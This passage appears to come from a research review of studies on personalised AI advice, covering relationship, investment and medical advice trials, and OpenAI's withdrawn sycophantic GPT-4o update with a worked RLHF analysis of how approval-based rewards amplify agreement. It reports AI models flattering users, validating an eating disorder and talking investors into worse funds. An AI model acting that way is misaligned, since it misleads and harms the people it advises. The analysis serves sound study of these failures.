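LUCID could score the recommender on a second simulator trained on different listeners. This would catch some of the random errors, but not those that both simulators picked up from the same company's records. Chan and colleagues say that a live evaluation under clinical supervision is still needed. LUCID has already deployed the system, but the paper reports no measurements of how the system's recommendations affected real listeners.

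## Five days of relationship advice with and without personalisation

In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind asked 992 people what they thought of a chatbot that had given them relationship advice for five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a model with no personal information, a model with memories of their earlier conversations, or a model with a profile from a survey. All the personal information went into the prompt, so the trial tests context-based personalisation, the kind the big assistants use.

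The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing their main questions and planned analyses before collecting data. They corrected the results of the planned analyses for the number of tests, but not their other results, which are exploratory. Comparing two personalised groups with a control group on 16 outcomes requires at least 32 comparisons, and one or two of those would look significant by chance.

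### One adviser, three prompts

Every participant first completed a survey about their personality, moral values, politics, recent life events, hobbies and goals, which took a median of 26 minutes. For the survey group, Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the answers into a profile in plain English, so that a score of 4 out of 5 for focus became "often stays on task". For the memory group, a language model updated a summary of the person's conversations at the end of each day, and was instructed to record fine details such as fond childhood memories of eating fondue. The control group's model started afresh every day.

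Each conversation lasted 15 to 20 minutes and had a set topic. On the first day, participants drew up a blueprint for a healthy relationship. On the following days, they discussed how they showed appreciation, a relationship that drained them, a time when someone had hurt them, and a difficult conversation they needed to have. The researchers instructed both personalised models to use only relevant facts and to work them in without announcing them. For example, a model might suggest a particular dish at a new Thai restaurant to someone who liked spicy food and wanted ideas for a date.

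Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed all five, and dropout was similar in the three groups. At the end, participants rated the assistant on a seven-point scale for qualities such as how well it seemed to know them. Average ratings were higher than the control group's by 0.80 points in the memory group and 0.94 points in the survey group. Participants clearly noticed the personalisation, so a failure to notice it can't explain why it had so little effect on other outcomes.

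### Everyone warmed to the chatbot

To measure closeness, the researchers showed people seven pictures of their relationship with the chatbot, from distant to close, and asked which fitted best. Closeness rose in every group by 0.15 of a step per session, or about 0.6 between the first day and the last. Average closeness over the five days was 4.22 with a profile, 4.18 with memories and 4.16 with neither. Given the margins of error, either kind of personalisation could have raised closeness by up to about 0.3, half the rise seen in every group over the five days.

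Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose, by 0.14 points a session, and personalisation didn't change that rate. Ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed flat, so people weren't just giving higher marks for everything.

These are the main differences from the control group, in points on each measure's own scale:

| Outcome | Memory | Survey | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness, average of five days | +0.03 | +0.06 | Preregistered |
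| Self-rated depth of conversation, first day | −0.11 | +0.01 | Preregistered |
| Impossible suggestions accepted | +0.12 | +0.17 | Preregistered |
| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | +0.14 | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking the chatbot for advice | −0.08 | −0.07 | Preregistered |
| Comfort asking experts, relative to the chatbot | – | +0.30* | Preregistered |
| Willingness to act on advice, first day | −0.34* | −0.39* | Exploratory |
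| Extra growth in disclosures per session | +0.10* | – | Exploratory |
| Plausible suggestions accepted | +0.48* | +0.28 | Exploratory |
| Approval of seeking advice from AI | −0.22* | −0.15* | Exploratory |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference, and a dash means that the paper gives no figure.

Akbulut and colleagues attribute the general rise to repeated exposure. That is plausible, but the trial can't establish it because no group used the chatbot less often. The topics also changed each day, apparently in the same order for everyone. Planning a conversation you dread is a more practical task than describing an ideal relationship, so people might have found the chatbot more useful on the fifth day even if they had never used it before.

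### What a month of use changes

A longer trial found different trends. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They randomised whether the model had access to previous chats, whether participants discussed emotional or political topics, and how strongly the model was steered towards befriending them.

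Participants noticed the memory even more clearly than in the DeepMind trial. They rated how much the model remembered them at 83.6 out of 100 when it had access to old chats and 33.0 when it did not. Yet memory had no detectable effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model, or on their emotional and social health. It slightly shifted their view of the AI from tool towards friend (by 3 points out of 100) and made them see it as slightly more conscious (by 4.5 points).

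In the month-long trial, repeated use had mixed effects on how close people felt to the model. Their feeling that it understood them fell by 1.7 points a week, while their sadness when conversations ended rose by 1.9. Friendly models became less engaging over the month, and cold ones became more engaging. In emotional conversations, ratings of helpfulness fell by 0.28 points a session, whereas ratings of usefulness rose in the five-day DeepMind trial. That rise may therefore be temporary, or specific to the trial's five topics. In both trials, memory did little to improve people's opinion of the model.

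A smaller field study had similar results. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a chatbot for managing stress used stored data from the user's wearable device. Participants praised its tailored responses more than those of a chatbot without this data, but rated the two chatbots' recommendations about the same. Most people in both groups found the suggestions generic or repetitive. The groups also differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

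### A gap on the first day, before there were any memories

After the first conversation in the DeepMind trial, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the chatbot's advice. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, the clearest of the exploratory differences in attitudes. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may be put off by a model that seems to know them before they are acquainted.

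This can't explain the result in the memory group. On the first day, that group's model had no earlier conversations to draw on, so it had no more information about the person than the control model did. A better explanation, which the researchers give in a footnote, is that both personalised models had instructions that the control model lacked.

The researchers told the personalised models that they had the user's personal context and that very few of their replies should be generic. They also told the models to match the user's tone and emotional intensity, and to avoid escalating emotions. According to the paper, the researchers added the rule against escalation to every group's instructions after a pilot, but the control prompt in the appendix doesn't contain it. A model told to use details it doesn't have might write vague or presumptuous advice, and one that mirrors a hesitant user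 might sound unsure, but nobody has tested either guess.

On the first day, the model had the same instructions for the memory group as for the survey group, but no personal information about the memory group. The two groups' willingness to act on the advice differed by only 0.05 points, so adding a detailed profile made almost no difference that day. The wording of the prompt is more likely to explain the gap between the survey group and the group without personalisation.

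Willingness to act on the advice rose in every group over the week, and slightly faster in the survey group. Akbulut and colleagues estimate that the survey group still trailed by 0.1 to 0.2 points on the fifth day, although they write that it caught up, and that the memory group trailed by about 0.25 points. The instructions differed throughout, so every comparison with the control group mixes the effect of personal information with the effect of wording. A fourth group with the personalised instructions and a permanently empty profile would have separated the two effects.

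### Disclosures and paperclips

People in all three groups rated their conversations as about equally deep, but they seemed to reveal more about themselves when the model had memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts in people's messages. The count rose from day to day in every group, and faster with memory. Over the whole trial it averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 in the control group, a 10% difference that narrowly missed significance after correction.

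The extra disclosures in the memory group were mainly opinions and personal experiences. A model with memory can pick up a person's story from the day before, which gives them a reason to add to it, so people may have confided more without deciding to. If the effect is real, it reinforces itself, because each new disclosure adds to the model's memory.

The researchers tested over-reliance with a task unrelated to relationships. Participants listed up to 20 uses for a paperclip, and expected ten cents for each valid use and a further two dollars if all were valid. An assistant offered everyone the same 20 suggestions. Ten were plausible, such as resetting a router, and ten were supposedly impossible, such as slicing bread. The preregistered measure of over-reliance was the number of impossible suggestions people copied, and personalisation had no detectable effect on it.

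The memory group did accept about half a suggestion more than the control group, out of the ten plausible ones. This shouldn't count as over-reliance, since accepting good suggestions was the sensible way to earn the bonus. People may have been more receptive to an assistant that had remembered them. But the difference is exploratory (p = 0.027) and would not be significant after correcting for this many comparisons.

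The list of impossible uses is also questionable. It includes replacing a compass needle, which a straightened and magnetised paperclip can do, so some people who accepted an "impossible" suggestion may have correctly judged that it would work.

### Comfort with human advisers

Before and after the trial, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking an acquaintance, a friend, an expert such as a therapist, and an AI chatbot for personal advice. Afterwards they were most comfortable with the chatbot, rating it 0.62 points above friends and 0.66 above experts on a seven-point scale, after adjustment for their earlier answers. However, before the trial they were asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT in general, and afterwards about the one they had just used for five days.

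Neither kind of personalisation made people more comfortable with the chatbot. The survey group ended the week feeling more comfortable with experts than the control group did, the only preregistered difference between groups that reached significance. The table's figure of 0.30 is relative to each group's comfort with the chatbot. Comparing comfort with experts directly gives a gap of about 0.2 points. The result for friends was similar but just missed significance. Akbulut and colleagues disclose that they had planned a separate analysis for each kind of adviser but switched to a combined one.

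They report that comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups but held steady in the survey group. They attribute this to the survey data making the model seem more like a machine, and so less likely to take a friend's place. If so, the survey group should also have felt less close to its model, but its closeness scores were as high as the other groups'. The survey had asked about partners, family and therapy, so the model may simply have recommended talking to such people more often.

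It is also unclear whether the chatbot caused the fall in comfort. From the third day on, participants spent each session thinking about someone who drained them, someone who had hurt them or someone they dreaded talking to. Writing about the same topics in a diary might also have made human advisers seem less appealing, but the trial had no group that worked through them without AI.

### Personal data that people wanted kept private

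In other settings, personalisation does reduce trust. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 450 people an AI agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat, either with colleagues about work or with relatives about a trip. Participants first supplied real information about themselves and marked what they didn't want the others to know. Some agents had access to all of this information, some only to what participants were willing to share, and some to none.

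When users had to approve every message, they trusted the agent with full access 0.97 points less than the agent with no information and 0.88 points less than the agent with permitted information. They therefore trusted the last two agents almost equally. This fits the DeepMind result: using information that people are happy to share adds little trust, but using information against their wishes can reduce trust a good deal.

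The loss was smaller when the agent sent routine messages by itself and asked for approval only when a message seemed to contain something sensitive. People felt more in control than when they approved every message. Somewhat more of them also recognised leaks (68%, compared with 62%), perhaps because constant requests for approval are tiring.

The DeepMind participants had less reason to worry because they could skip any survey question and the model spoke only to them. They found all three versions about equally creepy and expressed similar levels of regret about what they had shared. In Zhang and colleagues' group chat, every participant whose agent had full access encountered at least one message with information they had asked to keep private. That study shows what happens when an agent reveals secrets, which is different from an adviser remembering what a user said the day before.

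### Why surveys link personalisation with trust

Surveys give a more favourable picture. In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven Western countries who used chatbots for emotional support. With other perceptions held constant, people who rated their chatbot one standard deviation more personalised trusted it 0.26 standard deviations more and saw 0.31 standard deviations more benefit in it. Perceived privacy had the strongest link with trust, at 0.49, but one of the privacy questions asked whether people trusted the chatbot with sensitive information, so the two measures overlap.

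The survey measures whether people think a chatbot is personalised, while the trials vary whether it actually is. Many other things also affect how personalised a chatbot seems. For example, *PRISM-X* participants usually called their favourite reply the most personalised. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people whose chatbot had no memory rated the friendlier models 13 points higher for personalisation. Liking a chatbot in general can therefore raise both perceived personalisation and trust, so the two can be correlated without either causing the other.

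Imagine 200 people, half of whom like chatbots. A random half of each group gets one with memory. Suppose memory makes a chatbot seem more personalised but has no effect on trust:

| | People | Find it personalised | Trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like chatbots, memory | 50 | 45 | 40 |
| Like chatbots, no memory | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Dislike chatbots, memory | 50 | 25 | 20 |
| Dislike chatbots, no memory | 50 | 10 | 20 |

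An experimenter finds that 60% of people trust the chatbot with memory and 60% trust the one without. A researcher who surveys the same 200 people finds that 67% of those who call their chatbot personalised trust it, compared with 51% of the rest. This assumes that, among people who like chatbots equally, trust doesn't depend on perceived personalisation. Both findings are correct, but adding memory to more chatbots would not make anyone more trusting.

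Trust can also increase personalisation, because people who trust a chatbot use it more and tell it more, which gives it more to remember. The survey by Amat-Lefort and colleagues questioned people at a single point in time, and all of them already used chatbots for emotional support, so it can't show whether trust or personalisation came first. The link was strong in France, Germany and the Netherlands but not statistically significant in Britain and the United States.

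These findings don't prove that personalisation has no effect on trust. Perceived personalisation rose by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations in the DeepMind trial, which would raise trust by about 0.2 if the survey's figure of 0.26 is causal. The researchers had planned for 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 but ended up with about 330, so the trial could have missed an effect of 0.2. They also measured closeness, competence and willingness to follow advice, but did not ask about trust directly.

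In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) did measure trust. They asked 407 people whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended for the risks of a flood barrier in a fictional city. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. For some participants, it explained its arguments with analogies from their job, studies or hobbies. These participants found the assistant much more personalised than the others did, but trusted it no more.

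The analogies didn't detectably change decisions either. In every group, between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. When the assistant had a neutral tone, the tailored version lowered people's confidence in the experts less than the untailored version did, possibly because the analogies made the answers about 21 words longer without adding information about the budget. People who trusted the assistant's competence were more likely to follow it, but they reported their trust after deciding, so some may have been justifying their choice.

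People can therefore follow advice at a high rate without personalisation. A non-personalised comparison group is essential, because researchers who test only a personalised assistant could attribute its persuasiveness to the user's profile when any fluent chatbot would have been as persuasive.

### What five days can and can't settle

The DeepMind trial covered only relationship advice, and it used assigned topics and facts that participants had stated themselves. An assistant that infers facts from someone's emails and calendar could be more useful, or more intrusive. Personalised tuning might also have different effects from a profile in the prompt, since *PRISM-X* participants preferred tuned models to prompted ones.

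Relationship advice might be unusually hard to improve with a profile. People explain most of what matters during a 15-minute conversation about a specific friend, and the control model had access to all of that. Knowing that someone rises early or enjoys museums adds little. Memory should help more when people return to the same problem over weeks, but this trial changed the topic every day.

The researchers also didn't assess whether the advice was good. Participants said whether they would act on it, but the researchers didn't check whether they did, or whether the difficult conversation they had planned on the last day went well. Amat-Lefort and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which up to 79% of people followed a chatbot's personal advice after a single 20-minute session, with no measurable benefit to their wellbeing two to three weeks later.

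## Personalised investment advice: satisfaction against suitability

Researchers could not score the relationship advice in the DeepMind trial because there is no agreed right way to handle a draining friend. Investment advice is easier to check. Regulators require it to be suitable, and *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) lists what an adviser must consider: the client's risk tolerance, age, income, investment horizon and need for ready cash. If researchers fix a client's needs in advance, experts can say which shares suit those needs, and researchers can then check whether a pleasant conversation led to a good decision.

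*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory study with 64 participants. The 60 who provided valid data were all students in Britain or Japan.

### An answer key for invented investors

Each participant in Takayanagi and colleagues' study played an investor whose needs the researchers had worked out with financial experts. One investor, Jason Matthews, is a cautious planner who wants steady returns from companies that can withstand a downturn, especially those that pay regular dividends. The experts turned this into three preferences: value shares (cheap relative to the company's profits or assets), regular dividends, and defensive shares, which hold up when the economy shrinks. They then scored four companies for him on a scale of 0 to 3, giving Coca-Cola 3, Walmart 2, JPMorgan 1 and Amazon 0.

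In the first stage, a language model interviewed the participant. It asked, for example, whether they wanted regular dividends, and explained what a dividend was if they didn't know. It then wrote a short profile of the participant. In the second stage, the participant discussed the four companies with the model, which now had the profile, and ranked the companies by how likely they would be to buy the shares. A non-personalised version of the adviser discussed companies without having a profile of the participant.

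The researchers measured decision quality as the rank correlation between the participant's list and the experts' list. With four companies, this is 1 minus a tenth of the sum of the squared differences in rank. A perfect list scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random lists average 0. If Jason swapped Coca-Cola and Walmart, he would score 0.8. He would score −0.2 if he moved Amazon from last to first and kept the other three in order.

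### What the interview got right

This is the share of preferences that the model and a human expert adviser recovered correctly:

| Investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-seeker | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious income-seeker (Jason) | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taker | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

With two options for each preference, guessing would score 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taker. Takayanagi and colleagues report that the model struggled to resolve conflicting needs. An investor might want both risky investments and a regular income, and a model that records only one of these wishes gets the profile wrong. The human expert did as well with the risk-taker as with Jason, so a better interview could evidently have found the answer. But the human scores are all consistent with seven or eight correct answers out of nine, which suggests that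 the comparison was very small.

### Advice from a wrong profile

Participants' rankings scored 0.31 on average with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the non-personalised one. With the personalised adviser, rankings averaged 0.48 when the interview had succeeded, which was the only statistically significant gain over the non-personalised adviser. When the interview had failed, they averaged −0.23, which is worse than with no personalisation and about what Jason would get for putting Amazon first.

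An error in the interview can lead the adviser to defend an unsuitable recommendation, because it uses the profile to make its case. If the model records one of Jason's three preferences the wrong way round, Coca-Cola matches two of the recorded preferences and Amazon one, so the adviser should still favour Coca-Cola, the right company. With two errors, Amazon matches two and Coca-Cola one, so the adviser can recommend Amazon as the company that suits Jason and answer any doubts. In the researchers' illustration, an investor worries, justifiably by the experts' standard, that Amazon is sensitive to economic swings, and the adviser replies that its cloud business is less affected by them.

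But the evidence for this harm is weak. The three averages are consistent if about a quarter of the interviews failed. Only around half of the 60 participants can have been in this experiment, since the others compared adviser personalities, so the −0.23 probably comes from seven or eight people. Seven random rankings would average −0.23 or lower about 15% of the time. The failures also weren't random, because a student who misread Jason's description would have misled the model in the interview and then ranked the companies badly whatever the adviser said.

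*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that a chatbot can talk people out of a good choice, because the experiment randomised whether the chatbot's advice was right. The 3,700 participants included people who played advisers and banks. Investors first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, from 15 to 100 units, and then chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% at the end, and the other charged 6 units and 3%.

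The better fund for each investor depends on the amount invested, whatever the market does, because growth is identical in both funds. Before growth, someone who invests 45 units keeps 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 with the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 with the second. Someone who invests 100 keeps 89.2 with the first and 91.2 with the second. The first fund is better up to 66 units and the second from 67.

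The chatbot, GPT-5 mini, had the investor's amount and both sets of fees. Asked neutrally, it identified the better fund 99% of the time. The researchers instead told it which fund to promote, chosen at random. These are the percentages of investors who picked the right fund:

| Adviser | Promoted the right fund | Promoted the wrong fund |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87 | 34 |
| Bank's chatbot, with its financial interest disclosed | 90 | 35 |
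| Another participant, paid to persuade | 80 | 49 |

Without advice, 64% of participants chose correctly. Even people who were good at the task could be misled. Among those who should have picked the second fund, 88% did so unaided, but only 48% did after the neutral chatbot argued against it.

This chatbot was instructed to give bad advice, whereas Jason's adviser would have treated its own profile as accurate. A client may also notice a false statement about themselves more easily than a misleading argument about fees. Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the wrong fund cost an investor less than 10 pence on average, so few people had much reason to check the arithmetic. With a pension at stake, they might check or ask someone else.

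### One answer that sets the portfolio

Takayanagi and colleagues used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the same small model that *PRISM-X* tuned. Newer models would probably conduct a better interview, but they can still rely too heavily on one of the client's answers. Ross and Lo gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented clients and measured which facts about the clients best predicted the portfolios the models recommended. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight, and income hardly mattered. The weight was spread more evenly in GPT-5.4, the newest and largest model. The older GPT-4o gave the most varied portfolios but depended more on risk tolerance than GPT-5.4 did, so advice can differ widely between clients and still ignore most of what they have said.

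People also don't answer the risk question consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) used a survey that asked American households the question in 2007 and 2009. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% switched to another of the four possible answers. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current models, twice each, changing only the risk answer. Where the answer had changed, the recommended share of savings in stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by about 4 points at most.

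Some of these people had really changed their minds, particularly as the 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys. An adviser should follow a real change and ignore a slip, but the answer alone can't show which it is. Bakshi and colleagues tested two remedies on 200 households. In each case the new answer was one level away from the old one, and the client had either picked it by mistake or meant it:

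| What the adviser does | Unwanted change after a mistake | Response kept after a real change |
|---|---|---|
| Advises at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Reads a note that such answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| Asks one clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The note made the models give less weight to every client's answer. In the main audit, it raised the recommended stock share from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk, which overrides a stated preference. The clarifying question worked far better because it got new information from the client. But the replies were scripted and unambiguous, and a real client might say "I'm not sure". The researchers also supplied the question, so the test doesn't show whether a model would ask it unprompted.

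### Health advice scored by doctors

A large medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), found a similar weak point. In it, 1,298 British adults worked through medical scenarios as if they were at home with the symptoms. For each scenario, doctors had agreed on the right course of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and listed the relevant conditions.

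When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, significantly worse than a control group who mostly searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge. The models alone identified the right course of action 56% of the time, while their users did so less than 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

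Information was lost both from user to model and from model to user. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66 to 73% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. Many users omitted the right condition from their answer even though the model had suggested it. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all now old, and none had a profile of the user. A better model might ask for the missing symptoms, but it would still have to communicate its conclusion to the user.

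Participants in both studies described somebody else's needs from a written page. This may exaggerate the problem in medicine, since a real patient can check whether their neck is stiff. In finance it may understate the problem, because Jason has three clear preferences that never change, while real savers often give a different answer when asked again.

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026) avoided role-play by asking 1,000 American adults to write prompts about their own finances. They then simulated whole lifetimes in which people followed GPT-5.2's advice. By the standards of economic theory, most people would do better than they do now, with larger savings buffers and more money in diversified funds. This is the most encouraging result for current models, although it assumes that people follow the advice.

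Men's prompts also led to higher recommended allocations to stocks than women's. About two-thirds of the gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest appeared when the researchers changed only the stated gender in otherwise identical prompts.

### The adviser people would rather use

In their second experiment, Takayanagi and colleagues compared an extroverted version of the personalised adviser with a conscientious one. Participants' rankings scored 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Yet participants rated the extroverted adviser about 6% higher on satisfaction and about 12% higher on intention to use it again.

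The poster's data don't firmly establish its conclusions that users can't distinguish good advice from bad and that personality drives trust. The difference in intention to use was statistically significant, but the difference in satisfaction was not (p = 0.179), and emotional trust was significantly higher only among people whose interview had succeeded. With about 30 people ranking four companies each, a gap of 0.14 in decision quality could easily be due to chance. The safest reading is that people were keener to use the extroverted adviser again although it gave them no better results, and possibly worse ones.

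Other experiments support the weaker claim that approval depends on things other than quality. In *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), the style of financial advice affected how 285 adults judged it, even though the recommendation stayed the same. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to health questions. The doctors rated some chatbots clearly higher than others, while the laypeople liked them all about equally. Lay opinion was sometimes informative, since laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when doctors rated them as more accurate. But the more accurate and complete doctors found ChatGPT's answers, the harder laypeople found them to understand.

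People may rate advice highly even if it doesn't change what they do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much money to give to a malaria charity. They rated AI advisers about 0.9 standard deviations above human ones for trustworthiness and quality of advice, but average donations did not differ significantly among people who had an AI adviser, a human adviser or no adviser.

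### What satisfaction ratings would teach an adviser

If a company used ratings like these for preference tuning, a conversation with the extroverted adviser would often be the preferred example and one with the conscientious adviser the rejected one. The DPO loss would then make the model more extroverted. Nothing in the training would push it to choose better shares, because the data don't record whether Jason ended up with Coca-Cola or Amazon. This would be a problem even if satisfaction were unrelated to the quality of the advice, because training strengthens whatever gets high ratings, as it did in *PRISM-X*.

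Personalised tuning would not solve this by itself. A model could learn that one client likes enthusiasm and another likes tables, which is useful, but each client's ratings would still be weak evidence of whether the shares were suitable. Clients' actual trades are also a flawed source to learn from, because investors panic and chase rising prices. *Conv-FinRe* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scored models both on matching the choices of ten investors with simulated portfolios and on ranking shares by each investor's inferred attitude to risk. Models that did well on the second measure often did badly on the first. The second measure is a weak standard, though, because the researchers inferred those attitudes from the same choices and judged each share on seven days of prices.

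A company could instead collect separate judgements of appeal and quality. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), raters rank replies once by what the advice seeker would most want to hear now and once by what would help them make progress, even if it is less comforting. The second ranking is still a prediction by raters who won't see the outcome. For investments, experts could check the recommendation against the client's circumstances, as they did for Jason. The company could then use satisfaction only to choose how to explain a suitable recommendation.

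Good advice may also have to contradict the client. *AI financial advisors and the surprising ways we put trust in AI*, from MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes an experiment on financial misconceptions. A chatbot designed to challenge people's mistaken beliefs changed those beliefs far more than an off-the-shelf chatbot did. The off-the-shelf chatbot did about as well as a text box asking people to reflect on why they held the belief. The researcher interviewed in the piece attributes the off-the-shelf chatbot's weaker result partly to its tendency to agree with users.

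## Training on users' approval: the withdrawn GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained the failure in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published with the withdrawal, and in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

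OpenAI says that besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a case reported by Bloomberg, in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder wrote about embracing hunger pangs and dizziness and asked for affirmations to celebrate them. ChatGPT's reply included the line "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

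### A new reward and a missing test

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals, which score replies for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

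A small change in reward weights can be enough to shift a model from correcting users to agreeing with them. OpenAI has not published its own figures, so the numbers in this example are invented. The main reward scores a correction 0.1 higher than an agreeing reply, while the thumbs reward scores the agreeing reply 0.3 higher. If the thumbs reward has a weight of 0.25, the correction leads by 0.025 overall. If the weight is 0.5, the agreeing reply leads by 0.05. If the model starts out agreeing half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective gives 44% agreeing replies at the lower weight and 62% at the higher one.

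OpenAI's offline tests looked good, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. It judges such trials by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so the trial measured much the same thing as the new reward and could not reveal that users were approving of bad replies. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

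The launch finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem, and that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT gets before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when user trials look good, and give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to offer interested users an optional early trial and to announce even subtle updates. In its earlier account, OpenAI said the problem arose because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily, but didn't explain how it would measure this. It also promised more personalisation, including a choice of default personalities, because one default can't suit 500 million weekly users.

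Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, noted that this was the first time OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs ratings and thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky.

The update was tuned on feedback pooled across users. It is still relevant to personalised tuning, which often learns from the same kind of approval but doesn't balance the preferences of a user who likes agreement against those of users who would rather be corrected. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that memory did so in general.

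### From a slight preference to a habit

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how a slight preference for agreement can become a large change in behaviour. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the model can agree with the belief or correct it. If raters prefer the agreeing reply 52% of the time, a reward model that fits their choices exactly scores that reply higher by log(0.52 / 0.48), or 0.08. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.08 / β). If β is 0.1, this factor is about 2.2, so a model that agreed half the time before training agrees 69% of the time afterwards.

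The arithmetic in Gârbacea's example of a 60% majority also applies to a single user who prefers agreement 60% of the time. The model ends up agreeing with this user 98% of the time, although the user preferred a correction in 40% of comparisons.

The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training:

| Agreement before training | After training on a pooled 52% preference | After training on one user's 60% preference |
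|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 98% |
| 10% | 20% | 86% |
| 1% | 2% | 37% |

Shapira and colleagues point out that amplification nearly disappears when the original model is confident in its own answer whatever the user believes. This is true for the pooled preference in the bottom row, but for the single user, even a model that originally agreed in 1% of its replies ends up agreeing in more than a third of them.

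A pooled preference of 52% for agreement could come from a population in which half the users prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time and half prefer it 44% of the time. Pooled tuning would make the model agree with everyone 69% of the time. Personalised tuning would make it agree 98% of the time with the first group and 8% with the second, an average of 53%. Personalised tuning can therefore reduce sycophancy overall while concentrating it on the users least likely to object.

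These figures assume that the reward model fits perfectly and that training reaches the exact solution. Real training is less exact, and raters in real datasets prefer agreement only weakly, but the example shows why even a weak preference could do harm.

### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues also give an exact condition for amplification. For a request that contains a false belief, let M₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the original model's agreeing replies, and M₀ the same average over its correcting replies. Training increases agreement if M₁ is greater than M₀, and reduces it if M₁ is smaller. When β is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, comparing the average scores of the two kinds of reply is enough.

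When β is small, training can increase agreement even if agreeing replies score lower on average than corrections. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 90% of agreeing replies score −0.1 and the other 10% score 0.5. Agreeing replies then average −0.04. But with β at 0.1, M₁ is about 15 and M₀ is 1, so agreement rises from 50% to 94%. This happens because training makes the model produce the few high-scoring agreeing replies far more often.

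Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made the model agree with the user more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others.

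Their proposed correction subtracts a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing reply when the user's belief is false:

λ = β log(M₁ / M₀), or 0 if this is negative

In the worked example, λ is 0.08 for the pooled preference and 0.41 for the single user, and agreement stays at 50% in both cases. They prove that this method changes the trained model less than any other way of stopping training from increasing agreement. But it doesn't remove agreement that was there before training, and they haven't tested it in a full training run. A developer would also need to detect agreement reliably and know when the user is wrong. Developers can check a sum or a date, but they have no reference answer for whether someone should leave their partner.

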